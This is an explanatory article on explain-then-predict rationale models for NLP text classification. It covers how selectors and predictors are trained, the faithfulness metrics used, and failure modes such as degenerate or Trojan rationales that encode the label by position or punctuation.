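# Explain-then-predict models in NLP: how they extract a rationale first, and why the prediction may ignore it

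## What an explain-then-predict model is, and what it promises

An explain-then-predict model is a text classifier that works in two stages. The first stage, the selector, picks a few words out of a text. The second stage, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs a label. The selected words are called the rationale, and they also serve as the explanation. If the model gives a review five stars, for example, a reader can see which words the predictor received. Much of the research on such models in natural language processing (NLP) builds on a model that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained from labels alone in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again* (Zhang, Rudra and Anand, 2021) uses the name "explain-then-predict", while other papers call the same design "select-predict" or "rationalization".

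### One review, two stages

Lei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a review from BeerAdvocate, a website where users rate beers. The reviewer calls the beer delicious, praises its color, notes that it has little carbonation and likes the aroma. The review also includes two ratings, five stars for look and four for smell. The task is to predict the look rating from the text.

The text enters the model as a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₗ), in which each xᵢ is a list of numbers standing for one word. The selector reads the whole sequence and outputs a mask z, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. In this example the ones fall on the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model then multiplies text and mask position by position, an operation written ⊙, which leaves the selected words intact and blanks out the others. Around the start of the rationale, the result looks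 like this:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text x | delicious | . | a | very | pleasant | ruby | red-amber | color | with | a |
| Mask z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked text z ⊙ x | – | – | a | very | pleasant | ruby | red-amber | color | – | – |

The predictor turns the masked text into the label, here five stars (or 1.0, since Lei and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1). The whole model m is therefore

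m(x) = predictor(z ⊙ x), where z = selector(x).

Everything the mask blanks out, "delicious" included, is the complement of the rationale.

This formula allows the selector to pass on the entire review, which would explain nothing. Lei and colleagues therefore require a rationale to be short as well as sufficient. A rationale is sufficient if the selected words alone lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text.

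The word "encoder" refers to different parts of the model in different papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", but DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call the selector the "encoder" in *ERASER*, a widely used benchmark.

### Explaining a finished classifier instead

The alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on full texts and then use a separate procedure to explain it. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang et al., 2021) calls such methods post-hoc. LIME, a well-known example, reruns the classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results to score each word's importance.

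LIME might well highlight the same six words in the beer review. But the classifier had the whole review as input, and the highlights are an estimate of which parts mattered. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no record of a network's true reasons to check the estimate against. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, repeat the standard worry that an explanation produced separately from the prediction can look right and still misrepresent the decision.

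Attention weights are the numbers many networks use to weigh the words they process. They belong to the classifier itself, but Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* why they still mislead as explanations. In a modern language network, the internal vector at the position of "color" can carry information from every other word in the review. A large weight on that position may therefore partly reflect "delicious", but a heatmap over the original words doesn't show this.

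### The promise

Explain-then-predict models restrict which words the predictor receives, rather than estimating which words influenced it. They mask the unselected words before the predictor processes the text, so information from those words cannot mix into its representations of the selected ones. Jain and colleagues call the resulting rationales faithful "by construction" because the snippet "was the only text available to the predictor". The predictor can therefore be as complex as its designers want. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe the same advantage as a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

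This guarantee means that the predictor must give the same label to any two texts that look the same after masking. Changing a word outside the rationale therefore cannot change the prediction if the mask stays the same. But the selector reads the full review, so changing "delicious" to "disgusting" may lead it to select different words, which may change the label. An unselected word therefore "contributes nothing" to the predictor, but this is not true of the model as a whole.

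*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how a rationale would be useful if it really were the basis of the decision. A person affected by a decision could dispute it by pointing to a word the model wrongly ignored. A developer could tell whether an error came from picking the wrong words or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Someone who did not know the correct answer could use the rationale to judge how far to trust the model's answer.

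### Faithfulness, plausibility and two scores

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. To show why the two must be kept separate, they give the example of a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

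Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. Researchers ask people for their opinion of the model's rationale, or measure how much it overlaps with a human rationale, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because people cannot see the reasoning that the explanation is supposed to match.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that now serve as the usual stand-ins. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text, p(r) the probability it gives that same label on the rationale r alone, and p(x \ r) the probability once the rationale is gone. Then

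sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x \ r).

Suppose a classifier gives the beer review a 0.90 probability of a positive rating for look. It gives 0.85 when shown only the six selected words and 0.30 when shown the review without them. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Both are good results, since a low sufficiency score means that little is lost when only the rationale remains, and a high comprehensiveness score means that much is lost when it is removed. Now suppose the probability stays at 0.80 without the rationale because the remaining text praises the beer's "relatively brilliant finish". Comprehensiveness drops to 0.10, even though the six words support the label as well as before. Comprehensiveness is sometimes negative, which means that removing the rationale raised the probability.

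The scores can disagree with plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues used attention and LIME to rank the words of each text in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, with the same classifier. Attention agreed better with the human rationales (0.244 against 0.208, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the words it ranked highest hardly affected the prediction. Its comprehensiveness, averaged over several rationale lengths, was 0.036, close to the 0.029 of a random ranking, while LIME reached 0.213.

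DeYoung and colleagues regarded models that select words outright as "inherently faithful" and reported only their agreement with human rationales, not the two scores. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Jacovi and Goldberg, advises against this assumption and argues that claims of inherent interpretability need checking by the same tests as any post-hoc method. It also recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a counterexample can be found for almost any method. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

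### The data

Most experiments on these models use a handful of datasets. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) introduced one of them, BeerAdvocate, which has about 1.6 million reviews with separate ratings for look, smell, taste, feel and overall impression. Two beer experts labeled each sentence in 1,000 of the reviews by the aspect it discusses. These labels mark a sentence's topic, which is not quite the same as the reason for a rating. The ratings are also correlated (0.64 on average), so words about smell help predict the score for look, and a selector that picks them can still do well on the task.

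The other three tasks come from ERASER, which gathers seven datasets with human rationales in a common format:

- Movie Reviews asks whether a long film review is positive or negative. The human rationales are phrases, and the original annotators did not have to mark every one that counted. They cover 7% of the text in the ordinary validation set, but 19% in a set of 50 reviews with exhaustive marking.
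- FEVER is a fact-checking task built on Wikipedia. The model receives a claim, such as that the San Francisco Bay Area contains zero towns, along with a passage, and must say whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. The human rationale is the sentence or sentences that settle the matter.
- MultiRC supplies a passage, a question and one candidate answer, which the model must label true or false. The questions require information from several sentences. Each human rationale belongs to the question, so the same sentences accompany right and wrong answers alike.

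| ERASER task | Training examples | Average length in tokens (words and punctuation) | Share of training text in human rationales | Annotator agreement (Cohen's κ; 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 1,600 | 774 | 9% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | 97,957 | 327 | 20% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | 24,029 | 303 | 17% | 0.73 |

The meaning of overlap with a human rationale varies across the three. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) notes that in fact-checking and question answering, the marked sentences contain the information needed for the answer, so finding them is part of doing the task correctly. A film review, by contrast, may reveal its verdict in many places, so a model that relies on phrases the annotators skipped is not necessarily wrong.

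### Four complaints

Critics have raised four complaints about models of this family, and they are easy to run together.

One problem is that the rationale can convey the label through something other than the meaning of its words. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a selector that marks words near the beginning of a text for one class and near the end for another, so the predictor can recover the label from the positions of the marked words alone. Liu, Niu and colleagues give an example, which they say is cherry-picked, where the selected rationale for a positive beer review is a single full stop. Researchers call this failure degeneration.

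A rationale can also consist of sensible words and still mislead, when the selector has in effect already determined the label. The selector processes the whole review. If one passage leads it to a positive label, it may pass on "pleasant" from another, simply because that word reliably makes the predictor output the positive label. The predictor does respond to the meaning of "pleasant", but the reasons for the decision are elsewhere in the review. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

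Some models that offer rationales still let the predictor see the full text. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, puts them in a separate category, "predict-and-explain", which includes models whose predictor uses both the input and the explanation. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier model, which learned its attention weights from human annotations, because its prediction phase "still has access to the input". This objection does not apply to a true explain-then-predict model, whose predictor receives only the masked text.

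The remaining complaint is that the selector learns only from texts and their labels, while human rationales that could have guided it go unused. Zhang and colleagues start from this complaint in ExPred, a model that predicts, explains and predicts again. Their abstract says that existing models "primarily consider the task input as a supervision signal", which is easy to misread. It means that the training examples pair each text with a label and leave out what annotators marked, not that the predictor receives the full input when it predicts.

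Three of these problems concern what drives a prediction: a signal hidden in the selection, a decision already made, and unmasked text. The neglect of human rationales is a problem with training. Fixing it would not necessarily fix the others, because one of the dominant selectors that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine is trained to mimic human rationales.

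## Training both stages together from labels alone

Lei and colleagues trained their model from labels alone, so the selector has to learn which words matter from the error in the final rating. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) call this a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs the predictor's feedback to find useful words, but the predictor can give useful feedback only after it has learned from useful words. In joint training, both modules start untrained and improve together on one shared loss.

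### Choosing the words

Like a tagger, the selector assigns a label to every word of the review, in this case the one or zero of the mask. Two recurrent networks process the review in opposite directions, one word at a time, each keeping a running summary. At each word, the selector uses the two summaries to compute the probability of selecting that word. The probability for "pleasant" can therefore depend on whether the sentence is about color or smell.

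The simpler version of the selector makes each choice independently, so the probability of a whole mask is a product:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x) × … × p(zₗ | x).

If the selection probabilities for the four words in the review "looks great, smells stale" are 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, then the mask 1100, which selects "looks great", has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46.

A model that selects each word independently has difficulty picking out phrases, because selecting "ruby" doesn't affect whether it selects "red-amber" beside it. Lei and colleagues therefore also built a sequential version, in which the probability of selecting each word depends on the earlier selections as well as the text. A small additional network tracks those selections.

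In both versions, the model samples a mask from these probabilities during training, so the same review can yield different rationales on different passes. This makes it possible to compare the rationales.

### The cost of a rationale

The predictor is another recurrent network. It processes the selected words and converts its final summary into a rating between 0 and 1. Its error is the squared difference between this prediction and the reviewer's rating y. To this Lei and colleagues add two penalties, one for each selected word and one for each break, meaning a place where the mask switches between 0 and 1:

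cost(z, x, y) = (predictor(z ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of breaks).

The first penalty keeps the rationale short, and the second favors phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

Suppose that the reviewer of "looks great, smells stale" gave the beer a 1 for looks, and that the penalties are 0.02 per word and 0.01 per break. Two possible rationales then have these costs:

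| Rationale | Mask | Prediction | Squared error | Word penalty | Break penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks great | 1100 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| stale | 0001 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Selecting all four words would give a total of at least 0.08, even with a perfect prediction, so "looks great" has a lower total than the full text. But "great" alone would incur only 0.04 in penalties. If the predictor gave it a rating of 0.87, the total would be about 0.057, and training would favor dropping "looks", the only word that identifies what was great. The penalties therefore influence what a rationale contains as well as its length. Lei and colleagues used much smaller values on real reviews, between 0.0002 and 0.0004 per word and twice that per break, and adjusted them until the rationales were neither too long nor too short.

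Because the mask is random, training minimizes the average cost over the masks that the selector might draw, summed over all training reviews:

minimize Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E[cost(z, x, y)], where z is drawn from p(z | x).

E stands for this average, the expected cost. If the selector chose "looks great" and "stale" with equal probability, the expected cost for the example would be 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.365.

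### Why ordinary gradients stop at the mask

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. For each adjustable number in the network, called a parameter, training computes how a tiny increase would change the loss, then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

This computation fails at the mask. Suppose a parameter change raises the probability of selecting "great" from 0.80 to 0.81. The sampled mask will almost always stay the same, and so will the loss, which gives a slope of zero. In the rare case where the mask digit for "great" flips, the loss jumps, which gives no usable slope.

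The expected cost varies smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly requires summing over every possible mask. A text of l words has 2ˡ masks, which is roughly 4 × 10⁴³ for a beer review of average length (about 145 words).

Lei and colleagues estimate the slope from samples instead, in the style of REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let θ be a parameter of the selector. Once a mask is fixed, its cost does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

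∂E[cost] / ∂θ = Σ_z cost(z) · ∂p(z | x) / ∂θ.

This is still a sum over all masks. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∂log p / ∂θ = (∂p / ∂θ) / p, which means that ∂p / ∂θ can be replaced by p · ∂log p / ∂θ:

∂E[cost] / ∂θ = Σ_z p(z | x) · cost(z) · ∂log p(z | x) / ∂θ = E[cost(z) · ∂log p(z | x) / ∂θ].

The result is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so during training we can estimate it by drawing a few masks and averaging the bracketed product over them.

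### What each module learns from the example

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the selector chooses only between "looks great", with probability p, and "stale", with probability 1 − p. A single parameter θ sets p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and starts at 0, where p is 0.5. The derivatives with respect to θ are then 0.5 for log p and −0.5 for log(1 − p).

- Drawing "looks great" gives the estimate 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03.
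- Drawing "stale" gives the estimate 0.67 × (−0.5) = −0.335.

The mean of the two is −0.1525, the exact slope of the expected cost. Because the slope is negative, raising θ lowers the cost, so training raises θ and makes "looks great" more likely.

A single draw can still change the model in the wrong direction. The estimate of +0.03 from "looks great" would make the better rationale slightly less likely, because every loss is positive and the method lowers the probability of whatever it draws. The much larger reduction for "stale" corrects this only over many draws. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance of such estimates grows with the number of random choices, which here is the number of words.

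A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average cost, from each cost. In the example, (0.06 − 0.365) × 0.5 and (0.67 − 0.365) × (−0.5) both equal −0.1525, so either draw gives the correct slope. Real reviews have far more than two possible masks, and for them a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Lei and colleagues mentioned such techniques as a possible improvement. Their own selectors had low precision early in training and found good rationales only after a period of exploration. The sequential selector generally learned faster, but the two versions performed similarly in the end.

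The predictor's parameters don't have this difficulty, because ordinary gradients apply once the mask is fixed. The penalties don't depend on the predictor, so it learns from the squared error alone. When it receives "looks great", it learns to raise its prediction from 0.9 toward 1. When it receives "stale", it learns to raise its prediction from 0.2 toward 1, and so to treat "stale" as a sign of good appearance. The slope of the error is eight times as steep for "stale" as for "looks great" (−1.6 against −0.2).

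Other reviews normally counteract what the predictor learned here. Over the whole training set, its prediction for "stale" moves toward the average looks rating of the reviews in which it receives that word, but the selector determines which reviews those are. Once the predictor has adapted to poor rationales, training can therefore favor a selector that keeps choosing them. This failure is called interlocking.

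### Differentiable substitutes for the coin flip

Later models mostly avoid REINFORCE by replacing the all-or-nothing choice with one that varies smoothly. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, do so with a distribution they call HardKuma. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which determine the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The mask value then comes from three steps:

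1. Draw a random number u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which is a sample from the Kumaraswamy distribution.
2. Stretch the result beyond both ends of the range, for example to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Set every negative value to 0 and every value above 1 to 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t ≈ −0.06 and a mask value of exactly 0. A draw of u = 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.575, and a draw of u = 0.9 gives t ≈ 1.08 and a mask value of exactly 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0, about 21% give exactly 1, and the rest give a value in between.

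All the randomness now comes from u, which does not depend on the selector. With u fixed at 0.5, raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the mask value from 0.575 to about 0.64. Because this change is smooth, the selector can be trained on the rating error with ordinary gradients. A draw that lands in the clipped regions has a slope of zero, so only fractional draws pass gradients from the predictor back to the selector.

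HardKuma also makes the rationale's length easier to control. The probability that a word's mask value is exactly 0 has a simple formula, so the expected number of selected words can be computed directly during training. Bastings and colleagues specify the share of the text they want selected, and training adjusts the strength of the penalty to reach it. When they tried the same adjustment with all-or-nothing choices and REINFORCE, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

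The drawback is that mask values are no longer always 0 or 1. Even at test time, if a fraction is the most likely outcome for a word, the model uses a fractional value and passes the word on at reduced strength. Words with a mask value of 0 are still fully excluded, so the guarantee holds if the rationale includes every word with a value above 0.

Gumbel-softmax, the method that Jang and colleagues introduced, starts from a different way of drawing a random choice. Each word has two options, "select" and "leave out", with probabilities π₁ and π₀. Adding a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log πᵢ and taking the option with the higher total produces exactly the right probabilities. Taking the higher total is again an all-or-nothing step, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth formula:

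yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the mask value is to 0 or 1. If the total for "select" is 0.5 higher than the total for "leave out", the mask value is about 0.52 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature turns blurred masks into nearly binary ones but makes the gradients noisier, so training often starts at a high temperature, where gradients are stable, and gradually lowers it.

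A blurred mask undermines the design because a word multiplied by 0.05 still reaches the predictor. The "straight-through" version avoids this by rounding the mask to zeros and ones when the model makes its prediction, but it computes gradients as if the mask were still smooth. These gradients are only approximate because they don't match the computation that produced the prediction.

Jang and colleagues compared these methods on images of handwritten digits. When a network of binary units was trained to complete half-hidden digits, its loss was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with the straight-through version (lower is better). In modeling whole digits, the loss was 112.2 with REINFORCE, 105.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 111.5 with the straight-through version, only slightly better than REINFORCE.

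Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, added the Gumbel technique to the 2016 rationale model to make training converge quickly and stably. *MIL-BERT* (2026) describes REINFORCE as the method researchers used before Gumbel-softmax became popular. In a more recent design, Dai and Goebel use versions of BERT, a language network already trained on large amounts of text, for both the selector and the predictor. They use the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1, and penalize the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target, such as 10% of a film review. Unlike the 2016 penalty, theirs also discourages rationales that are too short.

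### The objective in terms of information

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, state the goal of this training without reference to any particular network. The selector should find the short rationale Z that has the greatest mutual information with the label Y:

maximize I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), subject to limits on length and breaks.

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the text. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. The dataset fixes H(Y), so maximizing mutual information means choosing rationales that leave as little uncertainty as possible.

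Models that predict classes usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Liu, Deng and colleagues spell out the connection:

cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + (distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones).

An ideal predictor reduces the distance to zero, leaving only H(Y | Z). Training the predictor thus estimates how informative the current rationales are, and training the selector makes them more informative. The squared error used in 2016 works similarly, but the leftover uncertainty is the variance of the rating.

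This objective takes no account of what the words mean. Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a review whose smell rating could be predicted from any of three passages, which cover the smell, the taste and mouthfeel, and the overall verdict. They simplify each passage to a yes-or-no signal and choose the probabilities so that each signal matches the rating 90% of the time. All three then have the same mutual information with the rating, about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Only the description of the smell is the reason for the rating, but the objective does not favor it over the other two.

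The passages in this example at least have a real connection to the rating. In degeneration, the selector creates the connection itself, and the resulting rationale can still have maximum mutual information with the label.

The objective also gives the selector little reward for completing a rationale. Liu, Deng and colleagues give the example of a comment that calls the food delicious and says the writer likes it very much. Either half reveals the sentiment, so a selector that has found one gains little by adding the other. To test this on beer reviews, they replaced some of the words in the human rationales for aroma with random words from the rest of the review. Once more than about 60% of the words were genuine, restoring the others improved a trained predictor's accuracy only slowly.

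### What the beer experiments found

Training from labels alone still worked well in the original experiments, but Lei and colleagues first had to reduce the correlation between the ratings. For each aspect, they fitted a simple model that predicted its rating from the other four, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They omitted taste because its ratings remained too strongly correlated with the overall score.

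They then trained a separate model for each of three aspects and tested the rationales on the 994 reviews with sentence labels, measuring precision as the share of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect. For comparison, they trained an attention model and took the words with the highest weights. They also used an SVM, an older type of classifier, to pick words and word pairs. All the methods selected similar amounts of text, about 13% for appearance and 7% for smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). Bastings and colleagues later repeated the setup with HardKuma.

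| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector with independent choices (2016) | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector with sequential choices (2016) | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| HardKuma (2019) | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

The sequential selector beats attention by 7 to 16 percentage points. The independent version has most of that advantage too, trailing the sequential one by at most 1.5 points. HardKuma's biggest gain is on palate, where Bastings and colleagues' own reimplementation of the 2016 model scored 80.5%.

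The sentence labels mark only topics, so even a selected "the" counts as correct if it is in a sentence about appearance. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls the task relatively easy, because a single sentence with a clear opinion often covers each aspect, and a selector can find that sentence from its topic words. The paper also gives an example from a harder version of the task, where the whole text is about appearance. The reviewer writes that the beer looks "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", but the 2016 model selects "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". All of these words would count as correct under the sentence-level measure, although they omit the reviewer's clearest judgment.

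A second experiment used no human rationales. Lei and colleagues trained the model to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, and checked whether a few extracted words could replace a whole question. Using about 12% of the words, the sequential selector scored 54.6 on a measure of how highly the search ranks similar questions, slightly better than the 53.0 for full question bodies. Users' own titles scored 60.0.

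The same design does not reliably reproduce the earlier beer figures in other setups. Liu, Deng and colleagues reran it in 2025 as a positive-or-negative task, using Gumbel-softmax and selecting about 15% of the text. The precision of the rationales was 75.0% for appearance and 67.0% for aroma, and the aroma figure had a standard deviation of 12.1 points across five runs that differed only in their random starting point. They also cite earlier results for a version built on BERT, which selected 10% of the text. For appearance, this version predicted the label correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 78.2% in the 2025 rerun, but the precision of its rationales was only 40.0%. The two sets of runs differ in more than the network, so BERT may not account for the whole gap. The BERT version could predict labels more accurately while selecting much worse rationales because the training objective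 rewards only correct labels.

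## How a selection can give away the label without giving the reason

A rationale carries information both in its words and in the selector's choice of those words. If the selector infers the label from the full review, its choice can convey that label to the predictor, whatever the words mean.

### The first word or the last

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which introduced the term degeneration, illustrates the problem with a toy case. Each text belongs to one of two classes, and the full text always determines the class. The selector picks the first word if the text is in class 0 and the last word if it is in class 1.

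Suppose every beer review begins with "this" and ends with "cheers". Neither word reveals anything about the beer. But if the extractor selects "this" from every class 0 review and "cheers" from every class 1 review, a predictor that outputs class 0 for "this" and class 1 for "cheers" is always right.

This rationale is sufficient, because the label follows from it with certainty, just as it does from the full text. It is also only one word long. A label with two equally common values has an entropy of one bit, and the rationale removes all of that uncertainty:

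I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

No rationale can score higher on this measure, however well it explains the label.

The penalties on length and breaks can even favor the code. With the illustrative penalties used earlier (0.02 per word and 0.01 per break), "looks great" had a total loss of 0.06. If the selector picked the first word for every high rating, the predictor would receive only "looks". A predictor trained to use the code would still predict the rating exactly, with a total loss of 0.03, the lowest possible for a rationale that contains any words.

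The code works only if the selector can classify the text by itself. The selector then does the classification, and the words that determined the label stay in the complement, the part of the text it did not select. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore also requires the complement to be clearly less informative about the label than the rationale. During training, an additional predictor that receives only the complement enforces this.

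A position code also requires the predictor to know where the selected word was, which it can tell from the blanks around it. Other codes don't need this, such as the paper's example of a full stop standing for a positive label and a comma for a negative one. The paper also reports a real case, in which a model whose selector receives a predicted label as additional input selected ". looks", "no" and "no" for the beer that looked "like swamp water". According to the paper, such codes are likely to be less common when the model predicts numerical ratings, as in the original beer experiments, because ratings give the selector more detailed feedback than two classes do.

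Position codes also appear in ordinary training. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) trained models whose rationale is one whole sentence of a beer or hotel review. They found degeneration in most cases, usually positional. The selector eventually chose the first sentence for one class and any later sentence for the other class. A reader could easily miss this, because a complete sentence looks much more like a reason than a stray comma does.

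Plyler and Chi responded by filtering the saved versions of each model. They divided each review into ten equal parts and compared how often the rationale fell in each part for the two classes. They discarded any version in which the classes differed by more than 20% in any part. They applied the same limit to the first and second sentences separately, because the problem tended to occur at the first sentence. The filter catches codes based on position but would miss one based on punctuation or particular words.

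### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way that its readers would not expect. They describe three kinds:

- **The label is in the mask.** Besides using position, a selector could mark more than half of the text for one class and less than half for the other.
- **Arbitrary tokens stand for labels.** The code could be commas against periods, the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes.
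- **One class is the default.** Suppose a model sorts news into sports, business, technology and world affairs. The selector passes on telling words such as "goal" or "shares" for the first three topics and filler for the fourth. The predictor then outputs "world affairs" whenever no telling word arrives.

No list of such codes can be complete, because the definition depends on what readers expect. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a Trojan is "just as reasonable to the model as any other option" unless training explicitly counters it. A Trojan also counts as faithful in the usual sense, since the selected words were the predictor's only input.

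### A sensible word, chosen after the decision

A dominant selector can give away the label without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels the review negative. In its training data, "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", partly because people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive.

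The selector in this example has learned to mimic human rationales, and people tend not to give a country as their reason for disliking a film. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

A made-up example shows why the predictor learns to rely on such a word. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "disappointed" and 600 of them are negative, so the word alone indicates a negative review 60% of the time. The selector reads all the words in each review and passes on "disappointed" only if it judges the review negative. It judges 600 of the reviews negative and is right about 540 of them. When the predictor receives "disappointed", the review is therefore negative 90% of the time.

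The predictor learns to treat "disappointed" as 90% reliable, which is correct for the input it receives. But the improvement from 60% to 90% comes from "Iran" and other words that the predictor never receives. Someone who saw only the rationale would think the model gave "disappointed" too much weight.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two ways people might understand a rationale. It could be a summary, made before any decision and containing everything the decision rests on, or evidence, chosen afterward to support a decision that may rest on more than the rationale. If the selector predicts the label before choosing the rationale, the model really predicts, selects and predicts again. The rationale is then neither a full summary nor the evidence behind the first prediction, although the order of the two stages suggests a summary. Only a selector with no access to the task's labels would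 truly summarize, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that had one. Their own proposal, predict-select-verify, openly presents the rationale as evidence for a decision made on the full text.

### What the mask and the punctuation reveal

To test whether trained models leave such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a recurrent network to predict each model's decisions from the mask alone, without any words. They tested HardKuma, FRESH, and the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues. FRESH, by Jain and colleagues, trains its selector and predictor separately. The table gives the share of decisions that this probe predicted correctly. Dashes mark cases where training did not converge.

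| Task | Classes | Chance | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 2 | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 2 | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 3 | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
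| 20 Newsgroups (forum topics) | 20 | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |

Nearly all the results are above chance, so the masks contain some information about the decisions, but far less than in the toy case. If a model gives both labels equally often and the probe is equally accurate on each, 69.1% accuracy corresponds to about 0.11 bits, compared with one bit for the first-word and last-word code. A stronger probe might find more information.

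These results don't show that the predictor uses the signal, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. The predictor could use only the meaning of "delicious" while the probe succeeds for unrelated reasons. A mask has one digit per word, so it reveals the length of the text, and positive and negative reviews may differ in length. Reviewers may also put praise near the start and complaints near the end, and then a selector that picks words only for their meaning would still mark different places for the two classes. And if a model labels 55% of reviews positive, a probe can reach 55% accuracy by always predicting "positive".

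The results for FRESH suggest that such innocent causes matter. Its selector gets no feedback from the predictor, so training cannot reward the two modules for developing a code together, yet its masks still predict the label better than chance on all six tasks. They revealed less about the label than the 2016 model's masks on four of the five tasks with results for both, which is consistent with joint training adding to the signal. But the models differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of joint training.

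In a second probe, Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes based on tokens. For each rationale, they counted the capital letters, tokens, and punctuation marks such as commas, periods, dashes and brackets, then trained a small network to predict the model's decision from these counts. They also tried the same counts from the full text, which this time gave them a better baseline than chance.

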